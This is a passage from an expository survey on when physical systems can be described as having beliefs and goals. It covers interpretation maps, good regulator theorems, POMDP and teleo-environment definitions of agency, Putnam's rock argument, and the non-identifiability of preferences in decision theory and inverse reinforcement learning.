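Both interpretations are consistent at every count, so even a complete description of how the machine changes state doesn't determine which belief it has. The beliefs differ enough to change decisions. A reasoner with the second belief would pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the next flip is heads, but a reasoner with the first would not. The machine's counts don't affect any action. If they did, an observer would have more evidence about which belief it has.

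The dynamics do rule out some beliefs. A simpler machine might store only the difference between the two counts. A head followed by a tail returns this machine to the state it started in, so its belief must also return to what it was. This can happen only if h × (1 − h) is the same for every bias that the machine treats as possible, which limits it to a pair such as 0.8 and 0.2. The machine therefore can't be estimating a bias that might be anything from 0 to 1. But the pair could equally be 0.75 and 0.25, or 0.6 and 0.4. All of these interpretations also apply to the full counter, because its two counts determine their difference.

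### What the condition excludes and what it lets through

Every machine has at least one consistent interpretation, in which it is always certain of a single hypothesis. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor prove that many finite machines have no interpretation in which their beliefs vary with their state. Suppose that any input can take the machine from any state to any other, perhaps with a tiny probability. If the machine receives an input it considers possible, Bayes' rule determines what it should believe next. But it could end up in any state, so every state must carry that same belief. A finite machine's beliefs can therefore vary with its state only if some of its transitions are impossible.

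This is a severe requirement for physical devices. If noise gives every transition in a memory chip a chance of one in a billion, the chip has only trivial interpretations, however reliably it stores data. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor expect similar conditions to exist for approximate inference, which might tolerate noise, but they do not give one. The proof also shows that the condition depends only on which of the machine's transitions have probability zero, not on how probable the others are. The numbers in the attributed belief therefore come from the observer's model rather than from the stochastic process.

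In another respect the condition is too lenient. The 2021 paper describes a machine with three states and two inputs. We can think of the inputs as red and green light, and the hidden variable as a lamp's permanent colour. The machine starts undecided, and the first light it receives moves it to a state in which it is certain the lamp is that colour. If it is certain of red and then receives green, both sides of the equation are zero, so the equation holds whatever the machine does next, even if it jumps to a random state. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor compare this to the rule in logic that anything follows from a contradiction.

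The same gap permits much stranger attributions. A light switch stays where it is until someone presses it. An observer could say that the switch is certain in the "up" position that a distant lake is frozen, certain in the "down" position that the lake is not frozen, and certain in both that nobody will ever press it. This interpretation is consistent because the attributed belief rightly stays the same while nobody presses the switch, and a press is treated as impossible, so any change of belief is allowed after one. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor mention stricter rules that might close the gap, such as requiring sensible beliefs even after supposedly impossible inputs, but leave these for later work.

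Because the condition refers only to the machine, a consistent belief can be false. Suppose the coin counter receives heads and tails in strict alternation. After 500 of each, under the first interpretation, it still expects heads with probability one half, although the pattern makes the next flip predictable. It reasons correctly from the false assumption that the flips are independent. The free energy principle, by contrast, derives the attributed beliefs from the actual statistics of the system and its surroundings. Because the condition leaves out the surroundings, it allows such errors, but it also doesn't require the hidden variable to correspond to a coin or to anything else real.

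### Does successful control require a model?

Older research tried to show that some systems must have a model of the world because they control it successfully. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, concluded that a brain that regulates successfully and efficiently must learn by forming models of its environment.

In Conant and Ashby's theorem, the state of a system and the response of a regulator together determine an outcome. Regulation is successful if the outcome has the lowest possible entropy, a measure of unpredictability that is zero when the outcome is always the same. If the regulator chooses at random between two responses with different outcomes in some state of the system, it could reduce the entropy by always choosing the response whose outcome is already more common overall. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good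 Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2024) gives an example in which a regulator randomises in one of three equally likely states. It produces one outcome 5/6 of the time and another 1/6 of the time, with an entropy of 0.65 bits. If it stops randomising, the entropy falls to zero. An optimal regulator may still choose at random between responses that have the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby regard this as unnecessary complexity. If the regulator never randomises, its response is a function of the system's state, which is all they mean by a model.

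This is a very weak sense of "model". Even a regulator that always gives the same response satisfies the definition, and Harwood doubts that it is sensible to call such a regulator a model of anything. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect knowledge of the system's state, so a regulator that merely copied its input would also count as a model. Conant and Ashby themselves acknowledged that optimal regulators are not models if they are unnecessarily complex. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are highly unlikely to hold in real settings.

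A related idea from control theory, the internal model principle, holds that, under certain assumptions, a controller that can cancel out a disturbance must contain a model of the disturbance's source. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) connect this kind of model to interpretation maps. They prove that a controller with such a model can be consistently interpreted as reasoning about what is possible, without numerical probabilities. But the attributed beliefs are peculiar because, like those of the clock above, they change over time regardless of what the controller observes. The principle's assumptions are also strong. One is that the controller stops responding to the system once the system reaches its target. This assumption fails if noise keeps disturbing the system within an acceptable range.

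### The 2025 good regulator theorem

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, replace these assumptions with a minimal definition of regulation. They consider a deterministic agent and environment. At each step, the agent's state x determines an action, the environment moves to a new state y and produces a sensor reading, and the agent updates its own state. The definition uses two sets.

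- The good set G contains every pair (x, y) that counts as success. It may concern the environment, such as the temperature of a room, or the agent itself, such as its body temperature.
- A regulating set R is a non-empty part of G that the agent and environment never leave. If the present pair is in R, the next pair is too.

The agent is a good regulator if a regulating set R exists. An observer can then say that an agent in state x believes that the environment is in one of the states y for which (x, y) is in R, and wants it to be in one of those for which (x, y) is in G. A belief here is a set of possible states. To update it, one works out what each state would become after the agent's action and discards any that would have produced a different sensor reading. The new belief must include every remaining state, and it may include others because Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget.

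They prove that R is a regulating set if and only if these beliefs update consistently, are non-empty in at least one state, and always imply that the agent's goal is met. Each part of the definition of regulation corresponds to one of these conditions.

Suppose a heater raises a room's temperature by one degree per step when it is on, and the room loses one degree per step when it is off. The controller switches the heater on if the latest temperature is below 20 and off otherwise. The good set covers temperatures from 18 to 21. If the room is at 19 with the heater on, it warms to 20, the heater goes off, the room cools to 19 and the heater comes on again. The pairs (on, 19) and (off, 20) therefore form a regulating set. With this choice of set, the controller in its "on" state believes that the room is at exactly 19 degrees.

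The largest regulating set has six pairs, "on" with 18, 19 or 20 and "off" with 19, 20 or 21. If the observer uses this set, the same controller in the same "on" state believes only that the temperature is 18, 19 or 20. One step of heating turns these possibilities into 19, 20 and 21. A reading below 20 leaves only 19, which is among the possibilities for "on", and any other reading leaves 20 and 21, which are among those for "off", so this choice of R also gives consistent beliefs.

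The theorem repairs Conant and Ashby's result by applying to every good regulator in this sense, including those that are needlessly complex or that observe only part of their environment. It does so by redefining "model". Conant and Ashby's regulator was a model because its responses mirrored the system's states, whereas here a regulator is a model because an observer can attribute to it beliefs that update properly.

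The attributed model may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state and therefore only one belief, that the environment is somewhere in R. Since an environment in R stays in R, the doorstop never has to revise this belief. By contrast, a detective who uses clues to eliminate suspects would have beliefs that change with the evidence. Researchers in artificial life have built many agents that perform tasks with no apparent model. These are no longer counterexamples, because their models may be as trivial as the doorstop's or only slightly richer. It also follows that engineers can build a regulator without first building a model, which Conant and Ashby had thought necessary.

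Because the belief map is the regulating set written in another form, the theorem can't provide evidence that brains contain models in any demanding sense. It is better seen as a bridge law between a fact about dynamics and an attribution of beliefs and goals. Virgo and colleagues say it is not obvious how to extend the theorem to systems that involve chance. Part of the difficulty is that the original heated room, when in range, can always turn cold at the next step, so it is not certain to stay within any set of in-range states. A controller that keeps the room in range 75% of the time would not count as a good regulator, but one that failed from all but one starting point would.

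Wentworth's repair reaches a stronger conclusion from stronger premises. The regulator receives some data, stores a summary of it, and later receives further information that determines which decision it has to make. Wentworth proves that if the regulator always decides optimally and stores as little as it can, and the possible decisions are varied enough, then its summary must be equivalent to the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of each state of the system given the data. Two sets of data get the same summary if and only if they give the same probabilities to those states.

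Coin flips show what "varied enough" means. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After 3 heads and 1 tail, the probability of heads on the next flip is 2/3, the same as after a single head. A regulator that only bet on the next flip could store them as one case. But the probability that the next two flips are both heads is about 0.48 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so a regulator that might also have to bet on two flips must store the cases separately. If the coin's probability of heads is instead either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal probability, the regulator only needs to store the number of heads minus the number of tails. In this theorem, the true probabilities and the task determine what the regulator stores, which leaves the observer much less freedom in assigning beliefs to it. But the stored probabilities are correct by construction,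 so the theorem does not cover systems with false beliefs.

### What the observer adds

In the framework of interpretation maps, the states, the inputs and the transitions between states come from the system. The consistency of a given interpretation is then a mathematical question with a definite answer, and one could in principle test it by measuring the system. The observer chooses where the system ends, what the hidden variable is, and which model and map to use. To describe a regulator, the observer also chooses the good set and one of the regulating sets. Virgo and colleagues conclude that the beliefs and norms belong to the observer as much as to the agent.

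One way to remove the observer is to consider every interpretation the observer could choose. Under one consistent interpretation, the counter believes that the odds are 16 to 1, and under another it expects heads with probability 4/6. The existence of these interpretations is a fact about the counter alone, and it reduces completely to facts about the process. The claim that the counter believes the odds are 16 to 1 does not reduce in the same way unless something else selects that interpretation, such as a numerical score, a designer's intention, or an organism's need to keep itself alive.

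## Goals defined by what a system's behaviour is optimal for

If the coin counter acted on its counts, an observer would have more evidence about what it believes. But an action reflects a goal as well as a belief, as the umbrella example showed, so Nathaniel Virgo and several co-authors have proposed two definitions that attribute a belief and a goal together. In each, an observer invents a decision problem and checks whether any other behaviour would do better on it than the system's own. If none would, the observer may use the problem to describe what the system believes and wants.

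### The thermostat as a solution to a decision problem

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add actions and goals to interpretation maps. They model the physical system as a stochastic Moore machine, which is a machine in the earlier sense with an output determined by its current state.

The observer supplies a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which is a standard model of a decision-maker who cannot see everything that matters. It consists of:

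- hidden states, actions and sensor values;
- the probability of each next hidden state and sensor value, given the present hidden state and action;
- a reward, which is a number for each combination of hidden state and action.

The goal is to maximise the expected total reward, with each reward multiplied by a fixed factor below 1 for every step of delay. An ideal decision-maker keeps a probability distribution over the hidden states, updates it by Bayes' rule after every action and sensor value, and picks the action with the highest expected total under that distribution.

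On Biehl and Virgo's definition, a machine solves the POMDP under a given interpretation map if it meets two conditions:

1. The interpretation map is consistent, as before, except that each update now also takes into account the action the machine took.
2. In every state, the machine's output is the optimal action for the distribution assigned to that state.

An agent, in their terminology, is a machine together with such an interpretation.

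The controller of the heated room meets both conditions for a suitable POMDP. After a "cold" reading it enters an internal state in which it outputs "on", and after a "not cold" reading it enters one in which it outputs "off". The observer maps the "on" state to certainty that the room is cold and the "off" state to certainty that it is in range. The transition probabilities include, as before, 0.9 for a heated cold room and 0.7 for an unheated room in range. The observer must also supply probabilities for actions the controller never takes. Suppose an unheated cold room stays cold, and a heated room in range stays in range with probability 0.9. Each step in range adds 1 to the reward, each step of heating subtracts 0.5, and each step of delay multiplies rewards by 0.9.

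Let D be how much more a room in range is worth than a cold one, over the whole future, if the controller keeps to its rule. The room in range earns 1 now, while heating the cold room costs 0.5. The cold room is then more likely to be in range at the next step, with a probability of 0.9 compared with 0.7. Future value is discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, so D = 1 + 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.2 × D, which gives D ≈ 1.27. Heating a cold room raises the chance of being in range next by 0.9, which is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 1.27 ≈ 1.03, more than the cost of 0.5. Heating a room already in range raises the chance by only 0.2, which is worth about 0.23, less than the cost. The rule "on only when cold" is therefore optimal.

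The controller's behaviour remains optimal for any heating cost between 0.18 and about 2.19, so even with the beliefs fixed, it narrows the goal down only to a range. The controller never receives the reward, which exists only in the interpretation. The hidden states need not be real either. This observer left out the hot state, so the controller falsely believes that a hot room is in range.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines someone wiring a thermostat's output to an air conditioner, so that it cools the room it used to warm. Under Biehl and Virgo's definition, the old interpretation still holds because the thermostat itself has not changed. That interpretation still gives it the goal of a warm room, but the belief it attributes to the thermostat about what its switch does is now false.

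Beliefs can also come in degrees. Biehl and Virgo build a machine from a decision problem that Sondik solved in 1978. Its state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability of one of two hidden states. It takes one action if the number is below 0.1188 and the other if it is above. An interpretation can also assign the same belief to several internal states, so physical differences between those states need not correspond to differences in belief.

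Biehl and Virgo ask only whether an intentional description is consistent with a system's physical dynamics, which they assume the observer already knows, whereas Dennett would ask whether the description improves predictions. Their standard is strict because it requires exact Bayesian updating and exactly optimal actions. They present it as one example of a definition of agency and do not claim that all agents are rational.

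### Transducers and teleo-environments

An observer often knows what a system does without knowing its internal states. McGregor, timorl and Virgo developed a definition for this case in two companion papers.

*The physical mandate for belief-goal psychology* (McGregor and Chrisley, 2020) gives one reason for attributing beliefs and goals together. McGregor and Chrisley argue that assumptions about later events can legitimately support predictions about earlier ones. For example, someone who assumes that a mouse will end up at the cheese can predict which way it will turn. But if the cheese has moved and the mouse has not noticed, the prediction fails. McGregor and Chrisley conclude that such explanations need something like fallible beliefs.

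The system's behaviour, in McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, is a transducer, which specifies two things:

- the probability of each possible output now;
- for each output that can occur and each input that may arrive, another transducer, which describes the system's behaviour from then on.

The definition refers to itself without a starting point, but the mathematics of coinduction makes this rigorous. The definition is equivalent to describing the system by the probabilities of its outputs given its inputs, as with the heater's controller.

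Suppose a closed box is equally likely to contain a device that always outputs "on" or one that tosses a fair coin at every step. From outside, the box is a single transducer whose first output is "on" with probability 0.75. If that output is "on", Bayes' rule makes the first device twice as likely as the second, and the box becomes a transducer whose next output is "on" with probability 5/6. McGregor and colleagues call such a combination a mixture.

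A policy is a transducer that receives sensor values and outputs actions. A teleo-environment, from the Greek *telos*, or goal, is a transducer that receives those actions and outputs sensor values. At each step it also outputs either "success" or "nothing", a signal the policy never receives. A policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy has a higher probability of at least one success. Success may come before or after a step that outputs "nothing", so "nothing" does not mean failure.

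If a system's policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, an observer may attribute to the system the belief that the world works as the teleo-environment does, and the goal of bringing about the success signal at least once. This attribution doesn't depend on the system's real surroundings.

For instance, let success occur whenever the heated room is in range. Starting from a cold room, the controller eventually succeeds with probability 1, so it is optimal. A controller that never turns the heater off is also optimal, so attributing this goal to a system can make sense of its behaviour but isn't enough to predict it. McGregor and colleagues say that a teleo-environment specifies a policy only if that policy is the single best one. In that case, anyone who knows the teleo-environment can work out everything the system will do.

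### Updating as if success had not yet occurred

An attribution should remain usable as the system gains experience. In McGregor and colleagues' example, the system succeeds at the first step with probability 0.9 and enters environment X. Otherwise, it fails and enters environment Y. Its sensors cannot distinguish X from Y. Success then requires action A in X and action B in Y. Let us assume the right action always works.

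A policy that chooses A succeeds at least once with probability 0.9, because in Y it never succeeds. A policy that chooses B succeeds with probability 1, either at the first step or in Y. The optimal policy therefore chooses B, although the system is probably in X.

After the first step, ordinary Bayesian updating gives X probability 0.9. If the observer attributes this belief to the system, along with the unchanged goal of achieving a success from now on, A looks like the right choice and the system appears irrational. But the system's choice matters only if it has not already succeeded, so the observer can restore consistency by updating on the absence of success as well as on the system's sensor value and action. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering. It leaves only Y, even though the system has no evidence that it failed.

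There is an alternative that keeps ordinary updating. The observer can change the original teleo-environment so that it never gives a second success, which leaves every policy's probability of at least one success unchanged. At the second step the three attributions compare as follows:

| Attribution at the second step | Probability of Y | Chance of success with A | Chance of success with B |
|---|---|---|---|
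| Ordinary updating, repeat success allowed | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Updating as if there had been no success | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary updating, repeat success ruled out | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The last two descriptions both make B optimal, but one attributes to the system certainty that the environment is Y, and the other a belief that it is probably X. So how strongly the system believes something can depend on how the observer writes down its goal.

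McGregor and colleagues prove that value-laden filtering always works for a policy that is optimal among all policies. After any possible history, the rest of the policy is optimal for the teleo-environment updated in this way. If it were not, some other continuation would do better after that history. One could then build a new policy that copies the original except after that history, where it switches to the better continuation. Because the history can occur without a success, the switch would raise the overall probability of success, which contradicts the original policy's optimality. The argument is a version of Bellman's principle, which engineers use to solve long decision problems one step at a time.

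The theorem shows that the updated attribution is one of those that fit the system at the next step. Many others usually fit too, so the theorem does not show that the system has a single belief that changes over time.

### Every behaviour is optimal for something

Every system has at least one attribution, because every policy is optimal in the teleo-environment that McGregor and colleagues call "doom", where all policies have zero chance of success. An observer can therefore treat any system as an agent that believes its situation is hopeless.

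Doom does not specify a policy. McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy has a teleo-environment that specifies it if and only if the policy is deterministic, meaning that its past inputs and outputs always determine its next output. A system therefore need not resemble a real agent to have such a teleo-environment.

One half of the proof shows that a policy involving chance cannot be the only best one. Any such policy is a mixture of two others. For example, a policy that tosses a fair coin at some point is an equal mixture of one whose coin lands heads 60% of the time at that point and one whose coin lands heads 40% of the time. The mixture's chance of success is the average of the chances for its parts, so one of the parts must do at least as well as the whole.

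For the other half, McGregor and colleagues construct a teleo-environment that tests for a given deterministic policy:

- At each step it outputs a random sensor value, with all values equally likely.
- As long as every action so far has been the one the policy would take, it gives a success with probability 3/4.
- After a single different action, it turns into doom.

The policy never deviates. Its chance of having had no success after n steps is (1/4)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero, so it eventually succeeds with probability 1. Any other policy has some chance of deviating before its first success and then never succeeding. Suppose there are two sensor values, and a rival policy deviates only at its third action, and only after one particular pair of readings. Those readings occur with probability 1/4, and the first three steps all fail with probability 1/64. The rival therefore never succeeds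 with probability 1/256, which makes it worse than the original policy.

Any probability strictly between 0 and 1 would work in place of 3/4. If success were certain at the first step, the system's later actions would make no difference, so many policies would be equally optimal. For the same reason, any teleo-environment that specifies a policy must keep every sensor value possible for as long as the policy behaves optimally. Otherwise, the policy could respond in any way to an impossible value and still be optimal.

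The heater's controller is deterministic, so it passes the test. According to this attribution, it believes that temperature readings are random and unaffected by the heater, and that one wrong switch would permanently ruin its chances of success. A clock that ticks regardless of its input has the same kind of attribution.

Every behaviour is optimal for some task, and every deterministic behaviour is uniquely optimal for one. McGregor and colleagues describe this result as "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". It means that checking whether a system's behaviour is optimal for some task cannot show whether the system is an agent. Orseau, McGill and Legg had developed a method along these lines, which compares hypotheses about agents with hypotheses about other devices. Optimality alone separates deterministic systems from random ones, not agents from non-agents. The theorem does not rule out tests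 that restrict which tasks an observer may attribute to a system, but McGregor and colleagues say that they have no measure of which attributions are better.

Goals are easier to infer when the observer already knows something about the system's mind. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers infer a reward function from behaviour, usually in a known environment. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists assumptions under which experiments can, in principle, identify a goal. The agent must be fully observable, maximise utility perfectly and generalise perfectly to new environments, and the experimenter must be able to design those environments. Experiments that rely on these assumptions cannot test whether the system is an optimal agent, because they already assume that it is.

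Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms, that person acts as if maximising the expected value of a utility function, which is unique apart from its zero point and unit. This result from economics is stronger than that of McGregor and colleagues, but it also assumes more, because they start from behaviour without assuming that the observer knows the system's preferences. The teleo-environments that specify one policy can therefore differ by far more than a choice of zero point and unit.

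### Agents with limited memory

Real systems have limited memory and computing power, so they may behave as well as their limits allow without behaving optimally. McGregor and colleagues allow for this by comparing a policy only with others in a chosen class, such as those that need no more than a given amount of memory. Both the uniqueness theorem and the updating theorem can fail within such a class.

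Their main example adapts a puzzle by the economists Piccione and Rubinstein. A driver on a motorway with endless identical exits wants to leave at the second one but has no memory, and so must use the same probabilities at every exit. If the probability of continuing is p, the chance of passing the first exit and taking the second is p × (1 − p). This is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/4, so tossing a fair coin at each exit is the only best policy without memory. A driver who always exits or always continues never takes the second exit.

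The proof that random policies are never uniquely best does not apply here, because it would split the driver's policy into policies that do different things at different exits, which the driver cannot follow without memory. An equal mixture of "always exit" and "always continue" cannot replace the driver's policy, because neither ever succeeds.

Once the driver has passed the first exit, value-laden filtering gives the belief that the next exit is the right one. A rational driver with that belief would take the next exit, but the absent-minded driver tosses the coin again and succeeds half the time. A memoryless driver who exits with probability 0.9 would do better from this point, but would have had only a 10% chance of getting past the first exit. The absent-minded driver's policy is therefore optimal for the problem at the start but not for the updated problem after the first exit.

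This failure can also occur when the policy is deterministic. In another construction, a machine must give a "start" output and then repeat each of the two signals it may receive. This requires three different outputs, but the machine has only two memory states. The best it can do reliably is to start correctly and then mishandle one of the signals. After the start, this policy is no longer optimal, but the machine can't change it.

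McGregor and colleagues identify a condition under which the updating theorem still holds for a class of policies. For any two policies in the class, the class must also contain any policy that follows one of them until a particular history has occurred and then behaves as the other would. The class of deterministic policies meets this condition. Classes of policies with a fixed, finite amount of memory generally do not, because switching may require extra memory. The condition is sufficient but not necessary.

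Limiting the class of policies restores some of the information about mechanism that transducers leave out. Two devices may both output random bits, one because it has no memory and the other because it contains a coin-tossing circuit and plenty of memory. Only the first does as well as it can on the driver's problem, but an observer cannot tell the two apart from their outputs. The observer's choice of class must also be limited, because if a class contained a single policy, that policy would be uniquely optimal for every teleo-environment.

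### Goals as distributions, inputs and needs

Other definitions of a goal, set out in 2026, change what the observer has to supply. Levine compares the usual definition, a utility function, with one from theoretical neuroscience, a probability distribution over observations that gives high probability to those the agent would like to receive. The surprise of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability under this distribution. The agent picks the policy with the lowest score, which is the expected surprise minus the information the agent expects observations to give about hidden states.

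If the score were expected surprise alone, minimising it would be ordinary utility maximisation, with the logarithm of the goal probability as the utility. The information term can change which policy is optimal, even in the heated room. Suppose the goal gives "in range" probability 0.9 and "cold" 0.1, and the sensor shows the room's state exactly. Using natural logarithms, a policy that always keeps the room in range has an expected surprise of 0.11 per step and gains no information, so it scores 0.11. A policy under which each reading has a 10% chance of being "cold" has an expected surprise of 0.33 but also gains 0.33 of information, so it scores 0, which is the better score. With a fully informative sensor, this agent tries to match its goal distribution, whereas a utility maximiser would keep the room in range all the time. The same behaviour can therefore be optimal under one definition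 and suboptimal under the other, even when the goal probabilities are the same.

A different approach gives the system its goal as an input. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), a goal-conditioned policy takes a goal and a history and returns a probability for each action. The policy can be imperfect, but its chance of achieving each goal in some set must be at least a fixed fraction of the best possible chance. Levine reports a related theorem by Richens, Everitt and Abel. If an agent is competent at a large enough family of multi-step goals, its policy approximately determines the transition probabilities of its environment. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for goals that chain n sub-goals together.

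This leaves much less freedom in attributing beliefs than the teleo-environment framework does, because the observer sees how one system pursues many known goals. But the observer has to know which goal each input stands for, and the system has to be competent in its real environment. Levine notes that behaviour cannot determine both the goal and the agent's model of the world without further assumptions.

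*A Matter of Time* (2026) defines goal-directedness as the tendency of a self-maintaining organisation to preserve, recover or create the conditions it needs to stay viable, and objects to treating a goal as a target that an outsider assigns. A living cell has a goal in this sense, but the heater's controller does not if it lasts equally well in a cold room and a warm one. On this account, agency also requires a system to adjust how it interacts with its surroundings in light of what has not yet happened.

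## Too many interpretations and how to choose among them

If every system can be described as an agent, we learn nothing about a system by calling it one. The results on goals make this objection hard to avoid, since even a stone's behaviour is optimal in some teleo-environment. A related objection is that even a person, whom everyone counts as an agent, fits many different attributions. To answer both objections, a reduction needs a rule, stated without relying on the notions of belief and desire, that accepts some attributions and rejects others.

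### Putnam's rock

Philosophers of computation met this objection earlier, in a more extreme form. Many functionalists hold that to have a mind is to run the right program. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system runs every program of a certain simple kind, called a finite-state automaton, which consists of a set of states and a rule for which state follows which. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the argument for an automaton that alternates between states A and B:

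1. Take a rock from 12:00 to 12:07 and divide the period into seven one-minute intervals.
2. Outside radiation and gravity keep altering the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Let s1 stand for all the physical states it passes through in the first minute, s2 for those in the second, and so on.
3. Define A as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and B as "s2 or s4 or s6".

The rock then goes through the same sequence of states as the automaton, ABABABA. The same method works for any other automaton without inputs, including one that is supposed to model a mind.

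Chalmers replies that the argument ignores what would have happened in other circumstances. A system that runs the automaton must go from A to B however it got to A, and it must respect every transition in the rule, including those that do not occur in a given run. Putnam's A and B cover only the states the rock actually passed through. If someone had kicked the rock at 12:03, it might have entered a state that belonged to neither. The view Chalmers rejects, that matching the actual sequence of states is enough, is now called the simple mapping account. *Computation in Context* (2024) reports that this account is attractive at first sight but has few defenders.

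The stricter condition is still too easy to satisfy. Chalmers shows that a rock satisfies it for every automaton without inputs if the rock contains a clock, which steps reliably through a sequence of states, and a dial, which stays wherever it is set. Each dial setting provides a new sequence of clock states, which an observer can assign to transitions that have not yet occurred. Automata with inputs are harder to imitate, because the system must react differently to different inputs. But if a machine that always outputs zero also records every input it receives, it counts as running a program that tests whether numbers are prime and then outputs zero regardless. Chalmers therefore requires the automaton's state to have several components, each in its own part of the system, which change according to the automaton's rule for every combination of values. A system could fake this only by growing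 at every step, and with three components it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps.

The definitions of belief and goal in the previous sections already meet Chalmers's main demand. Because a policy covers every possible history, an observer can't credit a stone with a chess player's policy just because some record of its states can be matched to a game. The demand also means that a reduction must start from rules such as a controller's, as well as from the frequencies of what actually happens. In the heated room, the hot state has a long-run probability of zero, so the long-run distribution gives no value for P(heater on | hot), but the controller's rule does.

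The reply does not help against the theorem of McGregor and colleagues, which concerns complete policies. Putnam claimed that every system fits every description of a certain kind, whereas they prove that every system fits at least one description as an agent. Chalmers accepts this weaker sort of plurality. He holds that every system implements a trivial automaton with one state, and most implement several others, but whether a given system implements a given automaton is an objective matter. If one computer implemented two automata that each sufficed for a mind, he suggests, mental properties should be ascribed to pairs, each consisting of the system and one automaton. Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, argues that even under theories built to avoid Putnam's conclusion, the laws of nature allow a single system to implement different complex automata at once.

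### The same choices from different beliefs and desires

Decision theorists can use theorems to infer a person's beliefs and desires from their choices, but only if they assume how the two combine. In 1954 Leonard Savage proved that if a person's preferences between gambles obey certain axioms, those preferences maximise expected utility for exactly one probability function. That function, which represents the person's beliefs, is unique only if we assume that the person combines beliefs and desires by the expected utility formula.

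Lyle Zynda made this point in 2000 with a different formula. He multiplied every probability by 9 and added 1, so that impossible events get 1 and certain events get 10. For each possible outcome, he multiplied the utility by the new number and subtracted the utility once. The sum of these results over all outcomes is nine times the expected utility, so it ranks options in the same order as expected utility does. A person who fits the standard description therefore also fits one in which degrees of belief don't obey the laws of probability.

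The two descriptions may differ only in notation, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Edward Elliott takes this view in the draft paper *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, because Zynda's numbers preserve the structure of the original beliefs. Elliott also describes a more substantial change, in which an outcome's value depends on the circumstances in which it occurs.

Suppose someone will pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains tomorrow, and up to 50 cents for one that pays a dollar if it stays dry. One observer says that this person gives rain a probability of 0.5 and values a dollar equally in either case. Another says that the person gives rain a probability of 0.8, but values a dollar at 0.625 if it rains and at 2.5 if it stays dry. Multiplying probability by value gives 0.5 for each outcome on both accounts (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5),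 so the observers predict the same choice for every bet on the weather, although only the second thinks the person expects rain.

Constructivists see no real disagreement here, because they regard probabilities as a way of summarising preferences. Realists do see one, because they think that beliefs exist independently of preferences and help to cause them. On Elliott's version of realism, these are different psychological states. A realist could look for further evidence in the internal variables of the process, which might help, but the coin counter had two incompatible beliefs even when the observer knew its complete internal dynamics.

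Desires can also vary while the beliefs stay fixed. Early work by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell on inverse reinforcement learning found that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, as *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) recounts. Every policy then earns the same total, so none does better than the one observed. This resembles the "doom" environment, except that the system doesn't care what happens, rather than believing that nothing it does will succeed.

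So far the system has always chosen optimally by its own lights, which people often fail to do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, therefore divide a person into a reward function and a planner. The planner is a function that turns any reward into a policy, and it contains all the person's skill, bias and error. Any reward then fits any behaviour, since there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. Three extreme pairs fit every policy. Applied to the heater's controller, they are:

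- It cares about nothing, and its planner produces the rule "on only when cold" whatever the reward.
- It cares only about doing what this rule prescribes, and its planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- It dislikes doing what this rule prescribes, and its planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Preferring simple explanations does not rule out the three extreme pairs, even though they seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward generates the policy, so no pair that fits the behaviour can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each extreme pair needs only the policy and a few extra lines, so all three are close to the shortest pairs possible. Simplicity also does not separate a reasonable pair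 from its mirror image, in which the person wants exactly the opposite and plans to get as little of it as possible, because reversing both parts takes only a short instruction.

They also argue, without proving it, that the pairs we would find reasonable are considerably longer. In one experiment on a bias called anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair would have to specify how strong this bias is for each kind of good, and separate it from what the person really wants. Observing the person in more situations might not help, because the extreme pairs can be extended to fit the new observations.

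The argument depends on a programming language in which these constructions are short, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. It also considers only simplicity. People routinely judge each other's desires and mistakes, and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these assumptions normative and hold that they cannot be learned from observation. Without such assumptions, a record of behaviour is not enough to tell what someone wants from the mistakes they make in pursuing it.

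### Real patterns

In the 1991 essay *Real Patterns*, Dennett proposed that a pattern in data is real if it allows a description shorter than a complete listing, whether or not anyone has found it. For a row of 1,000 cells, each black or white, a complete listing takes 1,000 bits. If the colours alternate except for ten errors, stating the rule takes a few dozen bits and locating each error takes another ten bits, for a total below 200. If the colours are random, no such saving is possible. Dennett illustrated the idea with six printed frames of the same black and white bars, with random noise at levels from 1% to 50%. The pattern remains visible through a good deal of noise and disappears at 50%.

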